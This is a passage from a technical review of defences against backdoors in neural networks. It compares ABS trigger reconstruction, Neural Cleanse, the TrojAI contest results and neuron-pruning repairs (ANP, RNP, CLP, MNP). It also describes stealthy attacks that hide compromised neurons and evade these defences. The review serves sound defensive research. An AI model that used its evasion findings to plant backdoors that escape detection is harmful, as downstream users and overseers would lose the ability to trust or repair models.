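Suppose a defender has three images. Neuron A raises "car" by 8, 7 and 9, and never raises another label by more than 1, so its score is at least 7 − 1 = 6. Neuron B raises "deer" by 15 and 14 on two images but by only 2 on the third, so its score is at most 2. Neuron C raises "airplane" by 12 and "horse" by 11 on every image, so its score is 1. ABS ranks A first even though B and C have larger maximum effects. B's effect depends on the image, and C probably represents a feature that airplanes and horses share in the training images. Liu and colleagues found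 a neuron much like C in a CIFAR-10 network, where it raised two labels by similar amounts.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Many benign neurons pass this test too, because stimulation can set a neuron to values it never reaches in practice. In one backdoored digit classifier, a benign neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions. Liu and colleagues ran all the images they had through the network, with and without the trigger. The benign neuron never went above 1.8, which is too low to affect the label, while the compromised neuron reached 10.4 on a triggered image.

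The second stage therefore checks whether an input can actually activate the candidate. ABS searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that says where on the image the pattern goes:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

$$\text{cost}=w_1\,f_{\text{others}}-w_2\,f_{\text{candidate}}+w_3\sum m$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f_{\text{candidate}}$ is the candidate's activation on the altered image $x'$, and $f_{\text{others}}$ measures how much the rest of its layer has changed. Minimising the cost function raises the candidate's activation while limiting both the change in the other neurons and the number of pixels covered. A large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a maximum size, which was 6% of the image in most of the experiments.

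The term for the other neurons is needed because the activations of uncompromised neurons tend to rise and fall together. The same patch of fur or sky activates many of them, so it is hard to raise one without changing the others. Liu and colleagues expect a compromised neuron to be more independent, since the trigger has to work against any background. Their measurements fit this. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, the reconstructed triggers increased the activation of compromised neurons by an average of 102 times its original value. For candidates that turned out to be uncompromised, the largest increase was 7.6 times.

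Photo filters need a different search, because a filter changes each image differently. ABS looks for a simple transformation that computes each new pixel from the old pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbourhood. The search rewards transformations that leave the image looking similar.

ABS builds each trigger from 30% of the defender's images and tests it on the rest. The share of test images that the trigger sends to the target label is called the attack success rate of reverse-engineered trojan triggers (REASR). ABS reports a backdoor if a candidate neuron's REASR stands out from those of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

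### The 2019 evaluation

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They trained 170 of the backdoored networks themselves, using coloured patches, faint perturbations and two Instagram filters as triggers, and took the other seven from earlier papers. They gave ABS one image per label, and it reconstructed triggers for its ten best candidate neurons in each network.

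REASR was between 90% and 100% for nearly all the backdoored networks. The lowest was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, but the same detector without a backdoor reached only 5%. Networks trained to spread the backdoor over many neurons were harder to detect, but ABS detected them when it checked 40 candidates instead of 10.

These scores are somewhat coarse because one image per label means only ten images for CIFAR-10, so a single image can move the REASR by ten points or more. Liu and colleagues report the raw REASR instead of final verdicts, which they say depend on the settings. The scores show a gap between the two groups, but not how often ABS would have been wrong with a threshold fixed in advance.

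On average, two to eight of the ten candidate neurons in each network gave a trigger about as good as the best one. Liu and colleagues call these the compromised neurons. In 15 networks, they also searched for a trigger using all the compromised neurons together, and it looked no better than the trigger from a single neuron. This supports the assumption that one neuron is enough to expose the backdoor, at least in those networks. Other neurons may also have been involved, since ABS only tried to reconstruct triggers from its top ten candidates.

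Stimulation took 35 seconds for the quickest CIFAR-10 networks, 4,320 seconds for an ImageNet network, and 18,000 seconds, or five hours, for VGG-Face, which recognises 2,622 people. Reconstructing the triggers for VGG-Face added only 300 seconds. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation needed for stimulation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which is a problem for large language models.

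### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

The main rival was Neural Cleanse, the patch search by Wang and colleagues. Without using the network's internals, it looks for the smallest effective patch for each label, and it reports a backdoor if one label's patch is much smaller than the others. Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same networks. These are some of their results for patches and perturbations:

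| Networks | ABS: average REASR | Neural Cleanse, one image per label: detected | Neural Cleanse, all training images: detected | ABS: seconds | Neural Cleanse: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98% | 22% | 67% | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| German signs, VGG | 99% | 22% | 60% | 560 | 30,200 |
| German signs, ResNet110 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 1,580 | 50,400 |
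| VGG-Face | 100% | unfinished | unfinished | 18,300 | over 96 hours |

The original table lists all the percentages as detection rates, but they measure different things. Neural Cleanse's percentages are the share of backdoored networks in which it flagged the right label. ABS's are average REASR scores, where REASR is the share of images that a reconstructed trigger sends to the target label. A network with an REASR of 80% might count as detected or not, depending on the threshold. So we can't conclude from the 98% and the 67% in the first row that ABS found 31 percentage points more backdoors.

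The trigger size also put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because it assumes that triggers are small. Most patches covered about 6% of the image. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, Neural Cleanse found all the triggers that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. ABS has a similar limit, but the defender can change it. When Liu and colleagues kept the maximum mask size at 6% and used triggers covering 25% of the image, the REASR fell to 40%. It was at least 85% whenever they allowed a mask as large as the trigger.

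ABS's speed advantage over Neural Cleanse is clearer on networks with many labels, because Neural Cleanse repeats its search for each label. On a deep network with ten labels, the two took almost equally long.

### Antlers, and thirty networks of unknown origin

Some CIFAR-10 networks without backdoors reached an REASR of 80%. The patterns ABS reconstructed for them looked like deer antlers. Most deer in the dataset have antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them, and pasting antlers onto a picture of something else often made the networks classify it as a deer. Only two of the 20 clean VGG networks scored that high, and most of the others were below 65%.

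The problem gets worse for backdoors that affect only one class. Liu and colleagues planted ten of these in a CIFAR-10 network, each making the network classify images of one class as the next, and gave ABS five extra images per label. ABS found nine of the ten. But in a clean network the REASR for "deer" now reached 100%, because a pattern that has to change the classification of only one class is much easier to find.

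They also scanned 30 networks from a public collection, 15 that estimate age and 15 that classify gender, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. In one age network, a reconstructed trigger caused 88% of 1,000 test images to be classified as "25 to 32", while no other age network exceeded 57%. The highest score among the gender networks was 86%, but several others came close. Liu and colleagues judged the age network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The evidence supports little more than that, because an accidental weakness like the antlers could produce the same score.

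### ABS in the TrojAI competition

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran a series of public detection contests with the standards institute NIST. In each early round, entrants received a large set of image classifiers, about half of them backdoored and labelled as such, and submitted a detector that the organisers ran on hidden models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), later rounds covered text, object detection and reinforcement learning, and some tested repair instead of detection.

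The networks classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons and Instagram filters, and many backdoors affected only one class, which violates one of ABS's assumptions. The ABS group entered an enhanced version. According to Liu's code page, its trigger search also directly rewards a higher score for the target label. This makes it more like Neural Cleanse, since a pattern can now succeed without working mainly through the stimulated neuron.

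Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, from largely the same group, report how ABS performed on the labelled models of rounds 2 to 4. They also report what happened when they added a filter for false alarms, also called EX-RAY:

| Round and trigger | Backdoored networks flagged by ABS | Honest networks flagged by ABS | Backdoored, with EX-RAY | Honest, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
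| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 242 | 46 |

ABS found most of the backdoors but also flagged between 40% and 75% of the clean networks. The researchers accepted some of these false positives when they set a large maximum trigger size to avoid missing backdoors. Choosing this limit is hard because the polygon triggers in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, ABS could flag over 400 of the 552 clean networks.

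Like the antlers, the false alarms came from natural differences between classes. One network without a backdoor had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and ABS reconstructed a "trigger" that resembled one of the symbols. To check for this, EX-RAY finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between two classes, also swap the network's predictions. It then finds the set that accounts for the trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably a natural difference between the classes, and EX-RAY discards it.

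The competition ranked entries by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. An entry that gives every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.693. On the hidden models, ABS alone scored 0.685, 0.541 and 0.894 in rounds 2 to 4, which was barely better than this baseline in round 2 and worse in round 4. Adding EX-RAY lowered the loss to about 0.32 in all three rounds, and the combination came first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

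*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), another paper from the group, reports that ABS was 67%, 62%, 71% and 79% accurate on polygon triggers in rounds 1 to 4. The rise is misleading because about 67% of those models were clean in rounds 2 and 3, and 78% were clean in round 4. A detector that called every network clean would have been more accurate than ABS in round 2 and almost as accurate in round 4.

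ABS also made errors by overlooking compromised neurons. In one round 1 network, the stimulation test ranked the compromised neuron 134th, but ABS tried only the top ten, so it never reconstructed the trigger. In response, Shen and colleagues developed K-Arm, which chooses among labels instead of neurons. It keeps returning to the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest, and checks whether a trigger between two similar classes is equally easy to find in both directions. Its best version reached about 90% accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 without stimulating any neurons.

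ABS did much better on a small set of ImageNet networks in the same paper, classifying all of them correctly, including seven whose attackers had built the backdoor around chosen neurons. For six others with one-class backdoors, mixed with seven clean networks, it was also always right but took an average of 389,000 seconds (four and a half days) per network.

### Tests by other researchers

Dhonthi and colleagues reran ABS on seven kinds of small traffic-sign network with a red patch as the trigger. ABS reconstructed at least one working trigger for every kind, while Neural Cleanse found none for two of them. ABS was also about two to thirteen times as fast. Fainter triggers were harder, and ABS found no working trigger for some of the convolutional networks. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate, so their results don't bear on the weakness that TrojAI exposed.

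*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists detection rates for ABS with false alarms held to about 5% or less. ABS detected between 21% and 73% of backdoors that work on any image, depending on the dataset and type of trigger, and between 13% and 56% of backdoors that affect one class. Most of these numbers come from an earlier paper promoting a competing detector, so the settings may not have been the best for ABS. Still, the numbers fit the TrojAI results, in which ABS caught most backdoors only by also flagging many clean networks.

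Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic challenge in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They ran the published ABS code, which reports a backdoor when the REASR exceeds 88%, on VGG16 and ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The triggers were small white patches that worked on any image, the kind ABS is meant to detect. When half the training data was poisoned, the REASR was high. When only 11% or 1.5% was poisoned, the backdoors still worked on over 99% of triggered images, but the REASR was about the same as for a network without a backdoor, so ABS missed them all.

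Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates a backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many that have to act together, but they didn't trace the neurons to confirm this. In a second experiment, they kept the weights of the backdoored networks very close to those of clean ones, and ABS failed again. The REASR for a CIFAR-10 VGG16 was 56% with the backdoor and 58% without it, so any threshold that flagged the backdoored network would also have flagged the clean one.

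The first result is hard to reconcile with the 2019 evaluation, which included networks with 1% and 9% of the data poisoned and reported REASR scores of 90% or more. Qiu and colleagues note that the original table gives one score for all three poisoning levels, with no indication of whether it is the best of them. The software may also have contributed, since according to Liu's code page, one of the two released versions works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some architectures. But a ResNet18 or VGG16 with a small white patch is one of the most ordinary test cases in this field, and if ABS needs special adjustment to find the backdoor there, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the adjustment is right.

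## Scoring neurons by perturbation and by unlearning

ABS tests neurons one at a time. Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) instead perturbs all the neurons slightly at once, in the way that does the most damage, and then removes the neurons responsible. Later researchers replaced the perturbation with unlearning, which trains the network to do worse on clean data, or scored neurons from their weights alone. In their developers' tests, these methods beat fine-pruning with as few as 500 clean images. Almost all of them repair a network without determining whether it has a backdoor.

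### Why perturbed networks drift to the target label

ANP multiplies each neuron's weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and its constant $b$ by $1+\xi$. With inputs $h$ from the previous layer and a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the neuron's activation becomes

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w\cdot h+(1+\xi)\,b\big),\qquad -\epsilon\le\delta,\xi\le\epsilon$$

Every neuron has its own $\delta$ and $\xi$, and the budget $\epsilon$ limits their size. An optimiser sets them jointly to maximise the network's error on clean images.

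Wu and Wang perturbed the neurons of one clean and two backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbation pushed the backdoored networks towards the target label without a trigger.

Their explanation is that compromised neurons are dormant on clean images. Suppose such a neuron has $w\cdot h=2$ on a clean image and $b=-2.2$ (the numbers are invented). The sum is −0.2, so ReLU keeps the neuron off. A triggered image raises $w\cdot h$ to 8 and the activation to 5.8. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the optimiser can multiply $w$ by 1.4 and $b$ by 0.6, which gives 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48 on the clean image. The neuron is now on, and the later layers react as if they had received a weak trigger. The optimiser searches for errors of any kind, but a backdoored network already has a mechanism that can send almost any image to one wrong label, and activating it is an easy way to cause many errors.

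The same arithmetic suggests that ANP works best on compromised neurons that are only just inactive on clean images. If $b$ were −6, the largest possible sum would be 2.8 − 3.6 = −0.8, and the neuron would stay off unless changes in earlier layers also raised its input.

The backdoor itself, rather than uneven class sizes, seems to cause the sensitivity to perturbation. BadNets poisoning relabels images, so the target class had 7,250 training images and every other class had 4,750. The drift might therefore have come from the network's tendency to predict its largest class. But when Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, its error rate under perturbation was close to that of the ordinary clean network. A network backdoored with the SIG wave pattern, which leaves the class sizes unchanged, was also more fragile than the clean one.

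### From perturbation to pruning

To decide what to prune, ANP gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the loss on clean images and $n$ is the number of neurons. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The perturbation is added to the mask, so lowering a neuron's mask limits the harm that amplifying it can do. With $\epsilon=0.4$, a neuron with a mask of 1 can reach 1.4 times its original weights, while a neuron with a mask of 0 can reach at most 0.4 times.

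The algorithm alternates between the two problems:

1. Set all masks to 1.
2. Draw small random perturbations and take one step that increases the error, staying within the budget.
3. Adjust the masks to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
5. Set the weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero, and keep its constant $b$.

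ANP does not fine-tune the network afterwards. Many networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel to a standard range and then apply a learned scale and shift. The rescaling would cancel out the perturbation, so in those networks ANP perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift instead.

The method needs little data because it learns only one mask per neuron, 4,810 for a ResNet-18, instead of adjusting about 11 million weights.

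With 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, Wu and Wang obtained these results on ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, high learning rate | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7 / 100 | 87.2 / 3.0 | 90.2 / 0.5 |
| Blended | 94.8 / 100 | 89.0 / 10.2 | 93.4 / 0.5 |
| Input-aware, one target label | 93.9 / 98.5 | 84.9 / 1.7 | 92.6 / 0.9 |
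| Input-aware, each class to the next | 94.1 / 92.9 | 83.8 / 1.8 | 92.8 / 0.9 |
| LC | 93.8 / 99.9 | 88.3 / 1.2 | 92.7 / 4.0 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 94.3 | 88.6 / 0.4 | 93.4 / 0.3 |

Fine-tuning with a high learning rate removed the backdoors almost as well as ANP, but it reduced clean accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for ANP. After fine-pruning, ASRs ranged from 0.3% to 65%. With only 50 clean images, ANP kept every ASR below 6%, but clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points.

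The results also depended on which layer was pruned. In a small digit classifier, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.0%. When Wu and Wang restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, it pruned 150 of 512 neurons, but the ASR was still 4.4% and accuracy fell to 92.5%. They suspect that networks detect simple patches in their early layers. If so, fine-pruning is at a disadvantage because it prunes only the last convolutional layer.

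ANP's settings are harder to choose than the main results suggest. Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of perturbation steps per round on the Blended network:

| Steps per round | $\epsilon=0.1$: neurons pruned | ASR | Accuracy | $\epsilon=0.4$: neurons pruned | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.4% | 93.1% | 239 | 1.3% | 94.1% |
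| 5 | 235 | 1.1% | 93.0% | 281 | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 92.7% | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

More steps help when the perturbation budget is small and hurt when it is large. Wu and Wang think that a strong perturbation makes many ordinary neurons look sensitive too, so ANP prunes those and leaves some compromised ones in place. A defender, who sees only the accuracy columns, would choose the last setting because it has the highest clean accuracy, but it leaves a backdoor that works on almost a third of triggered images. Wu and Wang advise defenders to plant a backdoor themselves and tune the settings on it, and they found that the best range for $\alpha$ was similar across three attacks.

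### Forgetting clean data and recovering it

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) tries to isolate the backdoor by making the network unlearn its ordinary task, whereas ANP tries to activate the backdoor. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first trains the network to increase its error on clean images until accuracy falls to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Training on clean images should not change weights that only the trigger uses, so the backdoor should survive. In the experiments, the unlearned networks tended to give the target label for every clean image.

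The second stage freezes the damaged weights and learns one mask per filter, again between 0 and 1, to reduce the error on the same images. RNP then goes back to the original network and prunes the filters with the lowest masks. (Li, Lyu and colleagues say that unlearning works on "neurons" and recovery on "filters". By neurons they mean units inside a filter, down to single weights. Their filter corresponds to the channel that other researchers call a neuron.)

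Recovery deliberately uses a coarser unit than unlearning. Suppose that, on a picture of a deer, a clean filter adds 6 to the score for "deer" and a compromised filter adds 1 to the score for "airplane", the target label. Unlearning damages the weights inside the clean filter, which now adds only 0.5, so the network predicts "airplane". If recovery could adjust single weights, it would repair the clean filter and leave the compromised one unchanged, and the defender would learn nothing. But a mask can only turn a whole filter down. It can't raise 0.5 back to 6, so recovery restores the "deer" prediction by reducing the compromised filter to zero. The low mask value marks that filter for pruning in the original network, where the clean filter still adds 6.

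Li, Lyu and colleagues instead describe the second stage as the network reusing compromised neurons to make up for the lost clean features. The simpler account in the example already explains why the masks fall, and their ablations fit it. When they used the same unit for both stages, the backdoor features hardly changed. Recovery without unlearning left the ASR at 91% or more, since a network that already classifies clean images well gains little from having any filter turned down.

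They also tried unlearning without recovery, pruning the neurons whose weights had changed least. This assumes that neurons that change little when the network unlearns clean data belong to the backdoor. The ASR fell below 8% for all five attacks tested, but clean accuracy fell to between 12% and 41%. Small weight changes during unlearning therefore seem to identify the compromised neurons, but also many useful ones.

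The main test covered 12 attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images. The table gives ASR, clean accuracy and the number of neurons pruned:

| Attack | ASR before | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.5% / 91.6% / 94 | 0.2% / 92.2% / 41 |
| Trojan: trigger built around chosen neurons | 99.9% | 1.0% / 92.4% / 96 | 2.2% / 92.6% / 48 |
| Blended | 100% | 0.5% / 92.3% / 42 | 0.3% / 92.6% / 28 |
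| LC | 100% | 15.2% / 92.9% / 135 | 8.9% / 93.1% / 103 |
| SIG | 90.9% | 1.2% / 93.0% / 88 | 0.4% / 94.6% / 73 |
| Input-aware | 100% | 9.2% / 89.7% / 69 | 15.2% / 90.2% / 59 |
| WaNet | 99.1% | 13.1% / 92.6% / 126 | 11.0% / 92.8% / 92 |
| FC: features made to resemble clean ones | 100% | 74.8% / 82.0% / 199 | 1.8% / 90.9% / 155 |
| DFST: change of image style | 100% | 10.8% / 90.7% / 165 | 4.6% / 92.8% / 83 |
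| AWP: small changes to the weights | 94.4% | 0.7% / 92.6% / 56 | 1.0% / 94.2% / 40 |
| LIRA: trigger learned with the network | 100% | 20.3% / 87.8% / 158 | 13.5% / 92.3% / 112 |
| A-Blend: made to evade defences | 71.9% | 23.7% / 90.2% / 96 | 1.1% / 90.4% / 78 |

RNP had the lower ASR in nine of the 12 cases and averaged 5.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP. Much of that gap comes from FC, without which the averages are 5.3% and 8.7%. The pruning counts may matter more for the idea of compromised neurons. RNP removed between 28 and 155 of about 4,800 neurons (roughly 0.6% to 3%), whereas fine-pruning had to remove most of a layer. At least in these networks, a small set of neurons was enough to carry the backdoor, and the attacks designed to be stealthiest tended to involve more of them.

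RNP also depends on choosing the right cut-off for pruning. In the BadNets network, pruning 23 neurons left the ASR at 81% and pruning 41 reduced it to 0.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 92.2%. The experiments pruned until accuracy had dropped by about two points, which happened to be enough. More clean data sometimes made the results worse. For the input-aware and LC attacks, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% when the defender had 10% of the training set instead of 1%, possibly because these attacks' patterns cover the whole image and RNP doesn't separate them from ordinary features.

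### Scores from weights and activation statistics

The cheapest score is the weights-only bound of Zheng and colleagues, who assume that a channel which detects a small trigger must react strongly to small changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, they bound it by

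$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\;\le\;\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is here the most that the matrix $W$ can stretch any vector. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so comparing them only requires each channel's own weights. Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) removes every channel whose score is more than $u$ standard deviations above the average for its layer.

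With the threshold $u$ set to 3, CLP reduced the average ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Thresholds of 3 to 4 suited most of the networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9.

EP and BNP, two scores that Wu and colleagues include in *BackdoorBench*, assume that the trigger changes the distribution of a neuron's pre-activations, the values it computes before applying its nonlinear function. On a mixture of clean and triggered images, a compromised neuron's values should form two separate groups, unlike an ordinary neuron's. EP requires the poisoned training data, which someone who has downloaded a finished network won't have. BNP uses clean images and the network's batch normalisation layers.

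The size of a neuron's activation is a cruder statistic. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, reconstructed a trigger for a traffic-sign classifier and found that triggers raised the peak activation in the last convolutional layer more than the overall level. Pruning the neurons with the highest peaks reduced the ASR only from 82% to 48% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. A lower threshold brought the ASR to 43% but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The misclassification may not depend solely on the neurons whose peaks the trigger visibly raises.

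Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look at how large a filter's weights are compared with how much it contributes. Networks usually train with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the task doesn't need, so a filter with large weights should matter to clean accuracy. A compromised filter carries extra weight for a job that clean images never call on. The method, MNP, therefore looks for filters that are too large for their contribution. It combines three steps:

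- unlearning on clean images, with a penalty on large weights, to expose compromised filters that are small
- learning masks that shrink large filters wherever clean accuracy allows
- learning a second set of masks on the original network that enlarge the filters clean accuracy depends on, so that these survive the pruning

Pruning 30 neurons per network left an average ASR of 4.0% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.6% for RNP and 21.4% for CLP. CLP left ASR at about 10% or less on seven of the attacks, but between 59% and 66% on FC, DFST and LIRA, which shape the network's internal features during training. As with most comparisons in this literature, the researchers who ran the rival methods were also promoting a new one of their own.

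Li, Jiang and Yi also removed filters one at a time and measured how much the clean loss and the backdoor loss each rose. Removing some filters raised both. This contradicts the assumption, made by several earlier methods, that each neuron is either ordinary or compromised. It also means that pruning sometimes has to sacrifice accuracy to remove a backdoor, even with a perfect ranking.

### Lightly poisoned networks

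In most of these experiments the attacker had poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data. Li, Lyu and colleagues, and later Li, Jiang and Yi, repeated the BadNets test with fewer poisoned images out of 50,000. Each cell gives ASR and then clean accuracy after the repair:

| Poisoned images | ANP | RNP | MNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% / 91.6% | 0.2% / 92.2% | 0.5% / 92.1% |
| 2,500 | 1.6% / 78.8% | 0.3% / 90.3% | 0.4% / 92.2% |
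| 500 | 75.8% / 59.4% | 5.3% / 84.8% | 3.3% / 88.3% |
| 250 | 0% / 14.4% | 0% / 56.3% | 10.4% / 85.8% |

The zeros in the last row shouldn't count as successes, because the network lost nearly everything it had learned along with the backdoor. Its 14% accuracy is close to guessing among ten classes. Before any defence, 250 poisoned images gave an ASR of 99%, so the attacker had little reason to use 5,000. The MNP figures are only roughly comparable with the others because they come from separately trained networks.

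ANP's result with 2,500 poisoned images is also much worse than its developers, Wu and Wang, reported. They poisoned a similar share of images and kept 90.2% accuracy. Differences in training or tuning could explain the gap, and they would matter to any defender who has to choose settings without knowing the attack.

Qiu and colleagues attribute ABS's failure to detect some lightly poisoned networks to backdoors spread over many neurons. That explanation may apply here too. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the compromised neurons become harder to separate from clean ones, but they didn't trace the neurons to check.

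### The methods side by side

In a benchmark that did not promote any single defence, Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences against 12 attacks at five poisoning levels, from 0.1% to 10%. ANP did relatively well at all five levels, except against a few attacks. The comparison across poisoning levels used ASR, which a method can lower by ruining the network, and this may explain why the result seems to conflict with the table above. The results of EP and BNP varied widely between attacks, which suggests that the pattern in the pre-activations depends on the trigger and the amount of poisoning.

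CLP showed the opposite trend to RNP. The ASR after CLP usually rose with the share of poisoned data, although Zheng and colleagues had found that the share made little difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning involves more neurons, so removing a few outliers no longer disables the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know how much data the attacker poisoned therefore can't assume that very light or very heavy poisoning is easier to defend against.

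The choice of threshold very strongly affected both the ASR and clean accuracy for ANP, CLP and EP. Two methods that retrain the network instead of pruning it were much less sensitive to their settings. Most defences also did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. The Blended attack, which adds a faint pattern across the whole image, resisted most defences on all four datasets.

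*BackdoorBench* also tests more directly whether compromised neurons exist. Wu and colleagues fed each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and noted which images activated each neuron most. They scored the layer by the largest share of triggered images among any one neuron's top images. Across three convolutional architectures, this score was high where the backdoor worked well and low where it worked badly. Effective backdoors therefore tended to come with at least one neuron that responded much more strongly to triggered images. Like the trigger-activated change, this score requires the trigger and shows only a correlation.

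### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Wu and colleagues included one, ViT-B/16, in their benchmark. It was the most accurate of their four architectures on clean data, with 77% on Tiny ImageNet against 58% for ResNet-18. But their comparison of neuron responses across architectures covers only convolutional networks, and several of the pruning methods can't be applied to a transformer without changes. ANP, EP and BNP, as the benchmark implements them, use information from batch normalisation layers. ViT-B/16 instead uses layer normalisation, which rescales all the features of one patch together and keeps no running statistics for each channel.

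ANP's original formula would still apply to the neurons in a vision transformer's MLP blocks, since they have ordinary weights and biases to perturb. CLP is harder to apply to a transformer because its bound is the product of the stretching factors of a chain of fixed matrices. An attention head computes its mixing weights from the input, so no fixed matrix describes it and the product is no longer a bound.

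Abad and colleagues also included ViT-B/16 among the four architectures in their own tests, which covered 16 defences and more than 3,000 experiments. They found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the setup. This is a reason to doubt that the ResNet-18 figures would hold for transformers, but it doesn't show which neuron scores would still work on them.

The closest direct evidence about pruning comes from a transformer that classifies rows of tables. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter and colleagues (2023) pruned neurons by dormancy and had to cut half the output neurons in the feed-forward layers to remove the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they pruned, and the drop doubled when they also pruned the attention layers. They concluded that clean and triggered inputs might share neurons in this model. Fine-tuning afterwards recovered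 most of the accuracy, so the repair succeeded even though ranking neurons by dormancy had not isolated a separate set of compromised neurons.

### Stealthier backdoors

Every score in this family assumes that compromised neurons are unusually sensitive, unusually large or unusually resistant to forgetting. An attacker who controls training can try to hide these differences. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested two such attacks, one of which trained the backdoored network to imitate the activations of a clean one. The attacks still succeeded 13% and 18% of the time after pruning with RNP, and 25% and 54% of the time after pruning with ANP. Li, Jiang and Yi found that the DFST and LIRA attacks may produce compromised filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters the network doesn't use.

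More recently, Abad and colleagues also found that published defences performed substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks. Over 73% of the 183 papers they reviewed had tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly with simple visible patches. One reason for the drop may be that common scores agree poorly with the true activation change, as Iwahana and colleagues found.

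Stealthy backdoors may still leave outlier neurons despite these failures, because a score can miss a neuron that would stand out clearly to someone who had the trigger. On FC, for example, ANP missed the backdoor and left the ASR at 75%, while RNP found it, pruned 155 neurons and cut the ASR to 1.8%. But a defender can't be sure that a given score will work on an attack it hasn't been tested on.

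### Verdicts, and what happens to a clean network

Of the 32 defences that Wu and colleagues catalogue, only two determine whether a model has a backdoor, and neither is a pruning score. MNP, which is not in the catalogue, also does this. It ranks filters by size and by contribution to clean accuracy, and measures how well the two rankings agree before and after unlearning. In a clean network, unlearning should shrink filters at similar rates and leave the agreement intact. MNP reports a backdoor if the agreement falls to a fifth of its earlier value or less.

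MNP's average detection rate over six attacks was 98%, against 51% for Neural Cleanse. Li, Jiang and Yi don't report a separate false-alarm rate for clean networks, so we can't tell from this figure whether MNP distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones or flags too many of both.

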